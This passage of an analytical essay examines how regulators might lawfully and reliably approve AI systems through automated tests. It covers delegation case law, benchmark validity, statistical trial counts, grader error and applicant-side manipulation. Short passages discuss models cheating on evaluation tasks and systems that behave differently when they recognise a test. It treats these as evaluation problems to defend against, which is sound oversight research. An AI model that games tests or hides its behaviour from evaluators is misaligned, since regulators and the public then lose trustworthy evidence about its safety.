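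Parliament has sometimes removed doubt about whether a computer may make a minister's decisions by expressly allowing it. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make some of the minister's benefit decisions, provided one of the minister's officers is responsible for its operation. This provision would be largely unnecessary if Carltona already covered computers, although Parliament occasionally legislates for things that were already lawful.

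It is also easier to be responsible for a benefits calculator than for a language model that grades safety tests. Writing about regulated companies, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulators hold people responsible on the assumption that they know an activity's risks and can control them, and that autonomous AI weakens both parts of that assumption. Naming a responsible officer may satisfy a statute like the 1998 Act without giving anyone much control over the result.

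The Carltona principle applies only to ministers and their departments. A regulator that Parliament set up as a separate body generally needs a power to delegate in its own statute, and an independent testing company is not a civil servant in either case.

### Australia: whether anyone reached a conclusion

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich's accountant asked the Australian Taxation Office to cancel about $335,000 of interest on his late taxes. Pintarich owed about $1.16 million in total. An official, Ian Celantano, discussed payment with him and then typed details into a computer template, which produced a letter. In it, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by the end of January and described that sum as including interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the office agreed to cancel only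 a small part of the interest.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court of Australia judges held that the letter was not a decision to cancel the interest. A decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and to express it in an outward act. Celantano had reached a conclusion about the payment date but none about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that the letter naturally read as a full settlement and that the result might seem unfair, but they thought such mix-ups would be rare.

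Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that most decisions involve a mental process, but did not accept that every decision must match what the official had in mind. Celantano had the authority to decide, the request was in front of him, and anyone who received the letter would have taken it for the answer. In Kerr's view, the letter was no different from one an official dictates, signs and sends without noticing a typist's error. He reasoned that an agency could otherwise disown a decision by pointing to thoughts the recipient had no way of knowing. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare, since government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

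Kerr has the better argument on fairness, but the majority's reasoning stands because the High Court refused permission to appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018). A company could therefore receive an automatic approval, launch its product and then learn that it had never had an approval, because nobody at the agency had thought about its application. That would be odd, since the agency would benefit from its own failure to read it. The judgment doesn't make every automated approval void, though, because the majority described only what decisions generally involve and accepted that the description may not suit every context.

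A statute can avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the agency's own, as does the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which Kerr cited. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the federal government's bills, now treats express legislative authority as necessary for a system that makes an administrative decision under legislation (*Instructor Guidance Note*, 2026). According to OPC's *Automated decision making* (2025), Senate committees also check whether a bill would let a system make discretionary or evaluative decisions, or apply fixed criteria inflexibly where each case should be judged on its merits.

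Australia has no general statute on automated decisions yet, and its parliament has been considering two bills that differ on how much to leave to computers. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* described a 2026 bill on disability support that would let computers make "evaluative determinations". The term covers exercising a discretion and even forming a state of mind, so the bill would supply by statute the mental process that was missing in Pintarich. The other bill would let human assessors override a tool that classifies the needs of elderly people. Assessors had been unable to correct the tool's results, and the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate had passed that bill when iTnews reported on it, but the lower house had not.

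A broader law has been slow to arrive. In 2023 a royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, recommended reform. The government held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), and in July 2026 it committed to developing a framework. In September, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill (*Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government is still consulting on its own version and so is unlikely to support hers, according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

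### Germany: no discretion and no margin of assessment

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect in 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". Discretion is a choice about what to do once an applicant has met the legal requirements, as when an authority "may" grant a permit. A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether the applicant has met those requirements, and courts review such judgments only to a limited extent.

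A vague requirement does not necessarily bar automation. German courts usually decide for themselves what a vague legal term means and whether the facts satisfy it, so the authority usually has no margin of assessment. Section 35a could then permit software to apply a term that is hard to write down as a rule. A legislature that wants to avoid this should not permit automation for such terms.

The section applies only when no human takes part in the decision. An official needs no special permission to use a program's output and then decide for herself. But if she signs everything the program produces, an applicant could argue that the process was fully automated. In automated cases, section 24 of the same Act requires the authority to take account of relevant facts that the applicant has supplied and that the automatic process would not pick up, so an agency that automates approvals needs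 some way for a person to read them.

### European Union: when a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent.

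The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the article broadly in the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score, while the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were concerned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain how the score was calculated, and the article would not have applied to SCHUFA, which could.

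The European judges asked what usually happened, whereas the American judges in Consumers' Research asked who had the power to refuse. Under the European approach, if an official accepted 998 results in 1,000, that would be strong evidence that the evaluator had made the decisions, even if the official was free to disagree every time. The European approach is more realistic, because the power to refuse protects nobody if it is never used. But it could count against an official who follows a test because she has checked it carefully and found it reliable.

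Most applicants for approval can't rely on Article 22. The GDPR protects natural persons, so a company that wants to sell a drug, build a reactor or release an AI model has no rights under the article. An individual developer is a natural person, but a test of her software may involve no personal data about her, and then the GDPR would not apply to the test. Article 22 matters much more for permissions that depend on personal characteristics, such as a pilot's licence or a doctor's registration. For a company, the limits have to come from other EU law or from national law such as section 35a.

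Recent changes to these rules, whether proposed or enacted, still concern decisions about individuals. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The new wording would also make clear that the contract exception can apply even when a human could have taken the decision. Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, went further in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act defines solely automated decisions as those without meaningful human involvement. It allows them more widely, subject to safeguards, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data.

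### One threshold rule in five legal systems

Suppose an agency hires a contractor to run a safety test on AI systems and approves any system that passes. In one version, the agency consults the public and then publishes a rule that fixes the tasks, the grading method and a passing score of at least 90 out of 100. In another, the agency promises to approve whatever the contractor passes, and the contractor chooses the passing score.

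| Legal system | The agency fixes the threshold by public rule | The contractor chooses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably lawful if the statute lets the agency set such a standard by rule | Probably unlawful unless Congress authorised it |
| United Kingdom | Lawful if Parliament gave power to make a binding rule; a mere policy must allow for exceptions | Probably unlawful without statutory authority, since Carltona does not cover contractors |
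| Australia | Software needs express statutory authority to issue the approval; otherwise an official must decide | The contractor's role would also need statutory authority |
| Germany | Software can issue the approval if a legal provision permits it and no discretion or margin of assessment remains | A statute would have to give the contractor public authority |
| European Union, Article 22 | No objection from a company; an individual might have one if the test uses personal data | The same, except that the contractor's score could itself be the decision |

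When the agency sets the threshold by rule, its officials exercise their judgment once, in making the rule, and the contractor only measures. In the United States, this arrangement would resemble the private actuarial exam. The agency could even ask the contractor to recommend a threshold, as long as the agency considered the advice and adopted the number itself.

Under British and Australian law, an official who has a discretion must not "fetter" it by applying a policy rigidly. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a British department had a policy of refusing investment grants for items that cost less than £25. The House of Lords accepted the policy because the department was still willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A threshold of 90 that exists only as a policy therefore can't be absolute. The official would have to consider a developer whose system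 scored 88 and who could show that the grader had marked three answers wrongly, as well as evidence that a system that scored 93 was dangerous. A rule with the force of law can be stricter, if the statute allows it, but it may then oblige her to approve the dangerous system.

The obvious remedy is to make 90 a minimum requirement and keep a power to refuse for other reasons. This fits easily with American law, where an outside body's result can be a condition of approval, and it avoids the fettering problem. In Germany, however, section 35a would not allow full automation if the authority had a choice about whether to refuse. A German legislature could have an official decide exceptional cases and let software issue the remaining approvals, but it would have to define the exceptions precisely enough to leave the software no discretion.

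A contractor that chooses the threshold decides how much risk the public must accept. The FCC gave the state commissions a similar power, and an objection to the delegation would probably succeed even if the contractor chose sensibly. The agency can't fix the problem by keeping a theoretical right to intervene, because the D.C. Circuit held that vague claims of final authority do not make an unlawful delegation lawful.

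A contractor that can change the test can in effect lower the threshold, even if the published number is fixed. Suppose the threshold is 90% and a system gets 170 of 200 tasks right, or 85%. The contractor then replaces 40 hard tasks, 20 of which the system had failed, with 40 easy ones that it passes. The system now gets 190 right, or 95%, and the agency has to approve it. Any change to the tasks, the grader or the permitted configuration should therefore require the agency's approval. The agency can review these changes without publishing the tasks, which applicants might otherwise use to train their systems to pass.

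## Checking that a test result supports the decision

An agency can have the legal power to adopt a threshold of 90 and still learn little from a score of 93. The test may measure something other than what the statute asks about, or a small change in the set-up might have produced a 60. The evaluator may have run too few trials, and the automated grader may have marked some of them wrongly. An official should probably check for these problems in that order, since running more trials of the wrong test won't help.

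### From the statute to the score

Suppose a statute requires an official to refuse any AI model that would give substantial help to someone making a chemical weapon, and an applicant's model scores 40% on a set of chemistry questions. Before the score can support an approval, the official has to accept three claims that the score itself is no evidence for: that the questions cover the steps a weapon maker would find hard, that a model that answers them badly would also be a bad adviser over a week of conversation, and that 40% is low enough.

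*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) suggests starting with the claim someone wants to make and then working out what evidence it needs. A high score on a mathematics benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is good evidence that a model can solve similar problems, but much weaker evidence that it can reason in general. An official who notices such a gap can't switch to the narrower claim, as a researcher could, because the statute has already fixed the claim.

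The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, gives evaluators related advice in a draft called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft in January 2026, describes three groups of practices: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the announcement, automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Many regulators fit that description, which gives them a reason to use automated benchmarks but doesn't affect how much the results prove.

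Such guidance is mainly for the people who run evaluations. NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes with ten members, including Britain, Japan and the European Union, completed its first guidance in July 2026, as the AI Security Institute announced in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover how to interpret results. An evaluator could follow every recommended practice and give an official a sound score, and she would still have to work out what it meant for her decision.

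For dangerous knowledge, the most relevant quantity is usually uplift, which is how much a model adds to what its user could do without it. The direct way to measure uplift is to have two groups of people attempt the same task, one with the model and one without. These trials are slow, so evaluators may be tempted to use question sets instead. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with NIST's AI centre, partly to study how much a novice could gain from a model. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, and the best were about 67% accurate. To judge uplift, an official would still need to know what a novice could do with the models' answers. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* asked for comments on separate draft guidance for uplift evaluations,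 which suggests that the agency also regards them as a different kind of test from question sets.

A test can also measure the right quality in the wrong conditions. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine a company that offers its staff a mental health chatbot. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The system looks up his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside supplier's software classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a caring reply, and the company files a formal report about what may have been ordinary stress. An evaluator who tested only the language model would probably have found nothing wrong.

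Testing the whole application would reveal the false alarm but not which component caused it, and each supplier usually sees only its own part. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to also study how the parts interact. An official deciding on an approval can start with a simpler check, comparing the configuration in the test report with the one the applicant intends to release and asking about every difference. A new filter may block bad answers the bare model gave, but a new search tool may supply facts the bare model lacked, so she can't assume that the untested version is safer.

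### How the set-up changes the score

Even with the right test, the set-up can change a score by more than the difference between a good product and a bad one. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. A model takes the test through a harness, which is software that presents the tasks, keeps track of what has happened and carries out the model's moves. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which doesn't favour any company's models, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

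With a threshold of 80%, the choice of harness would have decided the case. Which harness is right depends on what the threshold is for. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, which is how the foundation uses it. If 80% is the minimum competence for some job, the official needs the score from the harness customers will get. If 80% is a danger level above which a model needs extra safeguards, the applicant would rather report the lower score, 62.7%. The official should use the higher one, because someone planning to misuse the model will look for the harness that works best.

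Scoring rules can matter even more. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR put the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Suppose a regulator had required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, roughly a working week. The model would have needed them under two of the three scoring rules. METR had also said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a 40-hour threshold would have been beyond the test's reliable range under any scoring rule.

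Evaluators can reasonably score a run in which a model cheats as either a failure or a success. For a customer who wants a week's work done, the run is a failure because the work wasn't done. An official who worries about what a capable model might do to reach a goal could regard the same run as evidence of both capability and a bad disposition. She would learn most from a separate count of cheating, because a single average hides it under either scoring method.

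The tasks may also be faulty. OpenAI's audits in 2026 found many faulty tasks in two coding benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs real software and automated checks decide whether the repair works. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions. Those faulty problems, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the whole benchmark. The rate among the other problems may be much lower, since OpenAI chose problems that looked suspicious.

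If those checks rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a threshold of 85% would refuse everyone who deserved to pass. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a threshold on this benchmark could also have wrongly approved a model that passed faulty checks by reproducing answers it remembered.

Deleting faulty tasks helps, but the official should insist that someone does it before seeing the applicant's results. A system that solves 400 of 500 tasks scores 80%. If 82 tasks are faulty and the system failed 70 of those, deleting all 82 raises its score to 388 out of 418, or 93%. Both scores are calculated correctly, but an applicant that chooses which tasks count as faulty after the test will find faults mainly in the ones its system failed.

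An average score also doesn't show how consistently a system behaves. One system might solve the same 80 tasks out of 100 every time, while another solves each of the 100 tasks on four attempts out of five. Both are 80% accurate, but a user can learn which tasks not to give the first system, and can never be sure that the second will solve a given task. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton University on NIST's draft, called accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and urged the agency to make reliability a separate objective.

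Consistency matters especially when a user can keep trying. If a model refuses a dangerous request 98% of the time, and the attempts are independent, someone who asks 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The test report should state how many attempts the evaluator allowed, and the official should compare that number with how many a determined user could make.

An agency that fixes the tasks and the grading method by rule therefore also has to fix the harness, the number of attempts, the limits on time and computing, and the treatment of cheating. It could also require results from several reasonable set-ups. The official would then have to judge which set-up most resembles real use only if the results fell on different sides of the threshold. Without rules on these points, the applicant chooses the set-up and may report only the result it likes. *A Conceptual Framework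 for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that governments without well-designed evaluations risk relying on "incomplete, misleading, or selectively reported information".

### How many trials are enough

A test with the right tasks and set-up still covers only a sample of what users will do. John deVadoss's October 2026 preprint, *Conformance as a Distribution*, sets out what an applicant should have to state about such a sample. He calls this statement a conformance claim: a particular configuration fails less often than a given limit, over a stated mix of uses, at a stated level of confidence, until an expiry date. The paper has one author, and all its experiments are simulations without a real AI system. However, its main statistical test is standard, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

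A failure rate is incomplete without a stated mix of uses, because the overall rate depends on that mix. A medical chatbot might fail on 1% of questions about colds and 10% of questions about drug interactions. If nine questions in ten are about colds and the rest are about drug interactions, it fails on 1.9% overall. If the questions are split evenly, the same chatbot fails on 5.5%. The test result can mislead if the stated mix is false or if the system recognises when it is being tested.

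In the paper's main example, the limit on the failure rate is 5%, the confidence level is 97.5% and the evaluator runs 400 trials. The system passes if it fails at most 11 of them. This maximum is well below 20, which is 5% of 400, because a system with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would fail 19 or fewer trials nearly half the time by luck. At 97.5% confidence, such a system may pass at most 2.5% of the time. It would pass 1.9% of the time with a maximum of 11 failures and 3.6% of the time with a maximum of 12, so the maximum is 11.

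The test catches systems at or above the limit reliably, but it also refuses many systems below it.

| True failure rate | Average failures in 400 trials | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | over 0.99 |
| 2% | 8 | 0.89 |
| 3% | 12 | 0.46 |
| 4% | 16 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.02 |

A system with a true failure rate of 3% is well within the legal limit, yet it would fail this test more often than not. Running more trials makes this less likely. In deVadoss's calculations, a system with a true failure rate of 3.3% passes 33% of the time with 400 trials and 91% of the time with 1,600. Since a false refusal harms the applicant, a regulator could set a minimum of 400 trials and let applicants pay for more. Applicants would have to fix the number in advance, because one that can stop whenever the count looks good will pass more often than calculated.

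A confidence level of 97.5% means that a system at or above the limit would pass at most 2.5% of the time. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 97.5% chance of being safe, because the share of passing systems that are unsafe also depends on the mix of applications, as in the earlier example of 1,000.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but in many test sets they aren't. Suppose an evaluator writes 40 scenarios and has software reword each one ten times. A system that fails one version of a scenario will probably fail several others. If the correlation between versions of the same scenario is 0.5, the 400 trials are equivalent to only about 73 independent ones, by a common approximation. With 73 trials, a system must pass every one to meet the same standard. An official should therefore ask how many separate scenarios there were, as well as how many trials.

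An official also needs to know whether a result applies only to the questions in the test or to all questions of that kind. AI 800-3, a February 2026 NIST report, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from "generalized accuracy" across all similar questions. It uses a statistical model to estimate how difficult each question is and how much of the variation in scores comes from different sources, and demonstrates the method with results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. An approval nearly always concerns questions that users haven't asked yet, so the official needs the generalized figure and its margin of error. That margin will often be wider than the one for the fixed benchmark, because it allows for the possibility that the evaluator happened to choose easy questions.

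The simplest version of the test counts every failure equally, so a system could pass with 11 trivial mistakes or with 11 that would each have killed someone. deVadoss considers weighting failures by severity a straightforward extension. A regulator could also set separate limits, such as 5% for ordinary errors and a far lower one for a listed set of grave errors. Testing against the lower limit would take many more trials, which is a serious problem.

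### Rare harms and small groups

When a test of *n* trials finds no failures, the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

If a system completes 400 trials without a failure, that shows only that its failure rate is below about 0.75%. Over a million uses, that rate would allow as many as 7,500 failures. To show that a harm occurs less than once in 100,000 uses, an evaluator would need about 300,000 independent trials in which the harm never occurs. Software can run that many trials, but experts can't read that many answers, and nobody is likely to write that many different scenarios.

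Extra trials drawn from ordinary use would hardly help in assessing deliberate misuse, because an attacker looks for the one wording that works and can then share it. An official considering such a harm would do better to ask whether skilled testers could make the system produce it at all, given plenty of time and the best available harness. If they can't, that is some evidence that ordinary criminals won't manage it either, though its strength depends on how good the testers were. If they can, the official has to judge whether other safeguards are adequate, and a low average failure rate should not reassure her much.

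A system can also fail often in a small group of uses but rarely overall. In one of the paper's simulations, 1% of a system's uses belong to a group in which it fails 15% of the time, three times the legal limit. It fails 2% of the time in the other 99%. The overall failure rate is 2.13%, and the system passes the 400-trial test with probability 0.849. Only about four of the 400 trials involve the group, and on average they produce fewer than one failure.

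Running more trials makes this worse. With 1,600 trials the system passes almost every time, because the test measures the overall rate more accurately and that rate is below 5%. The problem goes away only as the group grows. If the group made up 20% of uses, the overall rate would be 4.6%, and the system would pass the 400-trial test about 4% of the time.

To protect the group, the evaluator has to test it separately. deVadoss calculates that this takes 312 trials within the group if an acceptable system is to have at least an 80% chance of passing. An evaluator who draws cases at random from ordinary use would need about 31,200 to find that many. It takes far less work if the evaluator can look for relevant cases directly. If the group is questions about newborn babies, for example, paediatricians could write 312 of them without collecting 30,000 questions about adults.

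However, someone has to decide before the test which groups to check separately. An official who looks through the results afterwards will probably find some group with a high failure rate, which may be due to chance. For each kind of product, an agency could publish a list of groups to check, such as children, pregnant women and people who write in a minority language. A longer list protects more people but costs more to test. If the agency can't afford separate tests, it should at least state that its approval rests on an average.

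### Correcting for a grader that makes mistakes

All of these calculations assume that every recorded failure is real and that none went unrecorded. deVadoss acknowledges that his simulations leave out grader error. This omission may be small when a person marks a test with an answer key, but grader error can determine the outcome when a language model judges whether thousands of answers are safe.

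A grader can be wrong in two ways. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it leaves alone. The flagged answers are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the true failure rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

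Suppose the grader flags 400 of 10,000 answers, or 4%, and the legal limit on unacceptable answers is 5%. The grader's specificity is 99%, so it wrongly flags about 1% of acceptable answers. If its sensitivity is 70%, the true rate of unacceptable answers is 0.03 / 0.69, or 4.3%, which is within the limit. If its sensitivity is 50%, the true rate is 0.03 / 0.49, or 6.1%, which is over the limit. The applicant could submit the same test report in both cases.

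The official can account for these errors in the 400-trial test. A system at the 5% limit would, on average, be flagged in 4.45% of trials with the better grader and 3.45% with the worse one, so she can calculate the maximum number of flags from those rates instead of 5%.

| Grader | Most flags that can pass | Chance that a system with a 2% true rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 11 | 0.89 |
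| 70% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 9 | about 0.52 |
| 50% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 6 | about 0.32 |

An official who knows how inaccurate a grader is can correct for its errors, so that a bad grader doesn't lead to more false approvals. The correction makes good applicants fail more often, which gives them a reason to pay for a better grader. Without the correction they have no such reason, because a grader that misses failures makes every applicant look better.

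The official needs an estimate of the grader's sensitivity, and a small check gives only a rough one. If experts collect 30 real failures and the grader flags 21 of them, the estimate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 85%. With 4% of answers flagged, that interval corresponds to true failure rates of about 3.6% to 6%, so the official can't tell whether the system is within the limit. Real failures are also hard to collect when they are rare. At a failure rate of 2%, experts would have to read about 1,500 randomly chosen answers to find 30. The experts could instead test the grader on bad answers they write themselves, but invented failures may be more obvious than real ones.

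Published comparisons of language-model graders with experts usually report a single figure for overall agreement. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared pieces of work from many occupations. The automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, while they agreed with one another 71% of the time. In OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025), a test of whether AI systems can reproduce machine-learning research, the best automated judge had an F1 score of 0.83 against expert marking. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a grader's positive marks that are correct with the share of deserved positive marks that it gives. Both results are respectable for difficult material, but OpenAI was measuring its own graders, and neither test was about safety.

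There is less evidence on how well models grade dangerous material. According to FedScoop, Scale AI found "significant" variation between experts' and language models' ratings of how severe chemistry questions were. Scale was studying the models as products and gave no error rates for their grading. Still, a model that misjudges which questions are dangerous would be a doubtful choice for grading the answers.

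As with the impurity software, overall agreement can look good just because failures are rare, so it can't replace sensitivity and specificity in the formula. The formula also assumes that each answer has a correct mark, which is a problem when experts agree only 71% of the time, as they did in *GDPval*. In that case, an official could have two experts mark each answer separately and a third settle the differences. If they still disagree about many answers, the standard is probably too vague for any grader, human or automated, and the agency should rewrite it before testing anyone.

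Experts rechecking a grader's work need to include some of the 9,600 answers it did not flag, because those contain all the failures it missed. The grader would have missed about 130 failures if its sensitivity were 70%, and about 300 if it were 50%. In a random sample of 1,000 unflagged answers, experts would find around 14 failures in the first case and around 32 in the second. That difference is large enough for the official to tell which side of the limit the system is on.

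## Keeping the test independent of the applicant

An official can correct for a grader's known error rate, but not for choices the applicant never mentioned. An applicant can often decide, without falsifying anything, who runs the test, which version they test, which runs the official sees and what mix of uses the test represents. These choices may each have an innocent explanation, but applicants will tend to make the ones that favour approval.

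### How an applicant can shape an honest result

Suppose one evaluator's grader catches 70% of bad answers and another's catches 50%. Both evaluators are honest, but an applicant that knows the difference has a reason to hire the second.

Reporting only the best of several runs can have a larger effect. In the earlier 400-trial test, a system that fails exactly 5% of the time should be refused, and it has only a 1.9% chance of passing. If its maker runs the test 50 times with fresh questions, the chance of getting at least one pass to show the official rises to about 60%. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, included this practice in a simulation of the market for AI benchmarks. They modelled companies' public reporting by having each developer publish its best score so far.

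A real example of choosing the version comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tried 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. Meta's high public ranking came from an experimental variant tuned for conversation, not the model people could download. No approval depended on the ranking, but an applicant for approval would have a stronger motive to do the same. An official can limit both practices by requiring applicants to register the configuration and the number of runs before testing starts, and by getting the list of runs from the evaluator.

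The declared mix of uses is harder to check, because nobody knows the true mix before release. The medical chatbot described earlier fails 5.5% of the time if users ask equal numbers of questions about colds and drug interactions, so it has less than a 1% chance of passing the 400-trial test. If the company declares, even in good faith, that nine in ten questions will be about colds, the evaluator will test a mix on which the chatbot fails only 1.9% of the time, and the chatbot will have about a 90% chance of passing.

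deVadoss simulated this problem with 500 imaginary products, each with eight kinds of use and failure rates between 1% and 12%. In 421 of them, the true overall failure rate was above the 5% limit. When applicants declared their uses honestly, these 421 products passed with an average probability of 0.002. When applicants could shift the declared mix towards the uses their products handled well, without any penalty, the average rose to 0.457.

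His remedy is a financial penalty based on what users do after release. For each observed use, the regulator charges more the smaller the share the applicant declared for that kind of use. Under his formula, the chatbot company would be charged 0.02 points for a question about colds and 1.62 for one about drug interactions. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0.82, whereas an honest declaration would have averaged 0.50. The lie adds 0.32 points per use on average and raises the chance of approval by about 0.9, so it stops being worthwhile once the company must pay about three times the value of the approval for each point of the average.

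In the simulation, a penalty per point equal to the value of approval reduced unsupported passes only to 0.342. A penalty five times that value reduced them to 0.012, and one ten times that value reduced them to 0.0021, almost the same as with honest declarations. No finite penalty makes complete honesty always the best policy, because a tiny misstatement incurs almost no penalty and still slightly improves the applicant's odds. Tiny misstatements also hide little extra failure, so a regulator can tolerate them.

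Such a large penalty may be difficult to impose in practice. If it were ten times the value of approval, the chatbot company's lie would cost it an extra 3.2 times that value, and a small company might go bankrupt first. The regulator also has to see how people actually use the product, and a company may reasonably object that its users changed their habits after it filed the declaration. deVadoss leaves that last problem open.

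### A secret sample of real use

Some AI systems behave differently when they recognise a test. An honest applicant may not know that its system does this, so penalties for lying don't help. deVadoss considers a system that fails 6% of the time in real use but 2.4% of the time when it recognises a test. The probability that it wrongly passes is 0.743 if it recognises every test question and 0.087 if it recognises half of them.

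His solution is to take the test questions from real use. Before the period under review begins, an auditor randomly selects which cases to examine, for example the 12th, the 57th and the 301st. The auditor then publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the list without revealing it. The system handles all its cases as usual. Afterwards the auditor judges the selected cases and reveals the list, so that everyone can confirm it didn't change. Because the system cannot identify the sampled cases in advance, it can do well on them only by doing well in general.

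With this method, the system that fails 6% of the time passes with probability 0.002, the same as its chance of passing an ordinary test that it doesn't recognise. The secret sample therefore removes the advantage of recognising the test, but the other limits of a 400-trial test remain.

The method works only if someone can tell afterwards whether each answer was a failure, which is easier for a wrong dose than for bad advice about a marriage. The system must not be able to tell while it is working that it is being checked. The people who judge the answers must be independent of the applicant, because an applicant that controlled the marking could corrupt the result however carefully the auditor drew the sample.

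First approvals pose a more basic difficulty because the product has no real users yet. A regulator could allow a limited release and audit that, but any failures in the sample would already have affected real people. This may be acceptable for software that sorts invoices but not for a system that might help someone build a weapon. The method seems better suited to trial releases and renewals.

Keeping the test questions secret is a cheaper precaution that makes it harder for developers to train their systems to pass. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, private questions and scoring weights brought benchmark scores closer to users' satisfaction on most of the benchmarks but moved them further away on a few. Because they present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, those few exceptions justify checking a secret test against users' experience, but not publishing the questions.

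### Boeing staff acting for the regulator

The applicant can often run a test most cheaply, because its staff know the product and already have the equipment. The regulator gains nothing from the sale, but it may lack specialists and computing power, and politicians may press it to approve products quickly. An outside evaluator can supply the expertise but may depend on applicants for income. American aviation regulators try to combine testing by the applicant with testing by the regulator by letting some of the manufacturer's employees act on the regulator's behalf.

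Boeing selected and paid these employees, known as authorised representatives, and they checked much of the 737 MAX's compliance for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too steeply upwards. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

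The final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee, published in September 2020, described how important information failed to reach the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and he judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Several authorised representatives knew about the session, but neither they nor Boeing told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

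Delegation failed mainly because the Boeing engineers who had the relevant knowledge in 2012 depended for their careers on the company that wanted the approval. Having the FAA do everything itself might not have solved the problem. An FAA engineer working alone might never have thought to run that simulation, and the committee also criticised FAA managers for siding with Boeing against the agency's own specialists in some disputes.

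In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve each new representative individually, and to review the assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates findings on critical design features. A manufacturer's supervisors face civil penalties for interfering with a representative's work. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation against representatives harder but still possible, particularly through decisions about salaries and layoffs. Some risk of retaliation is probably unavoidable as long as the applicant employs the people who check its work.

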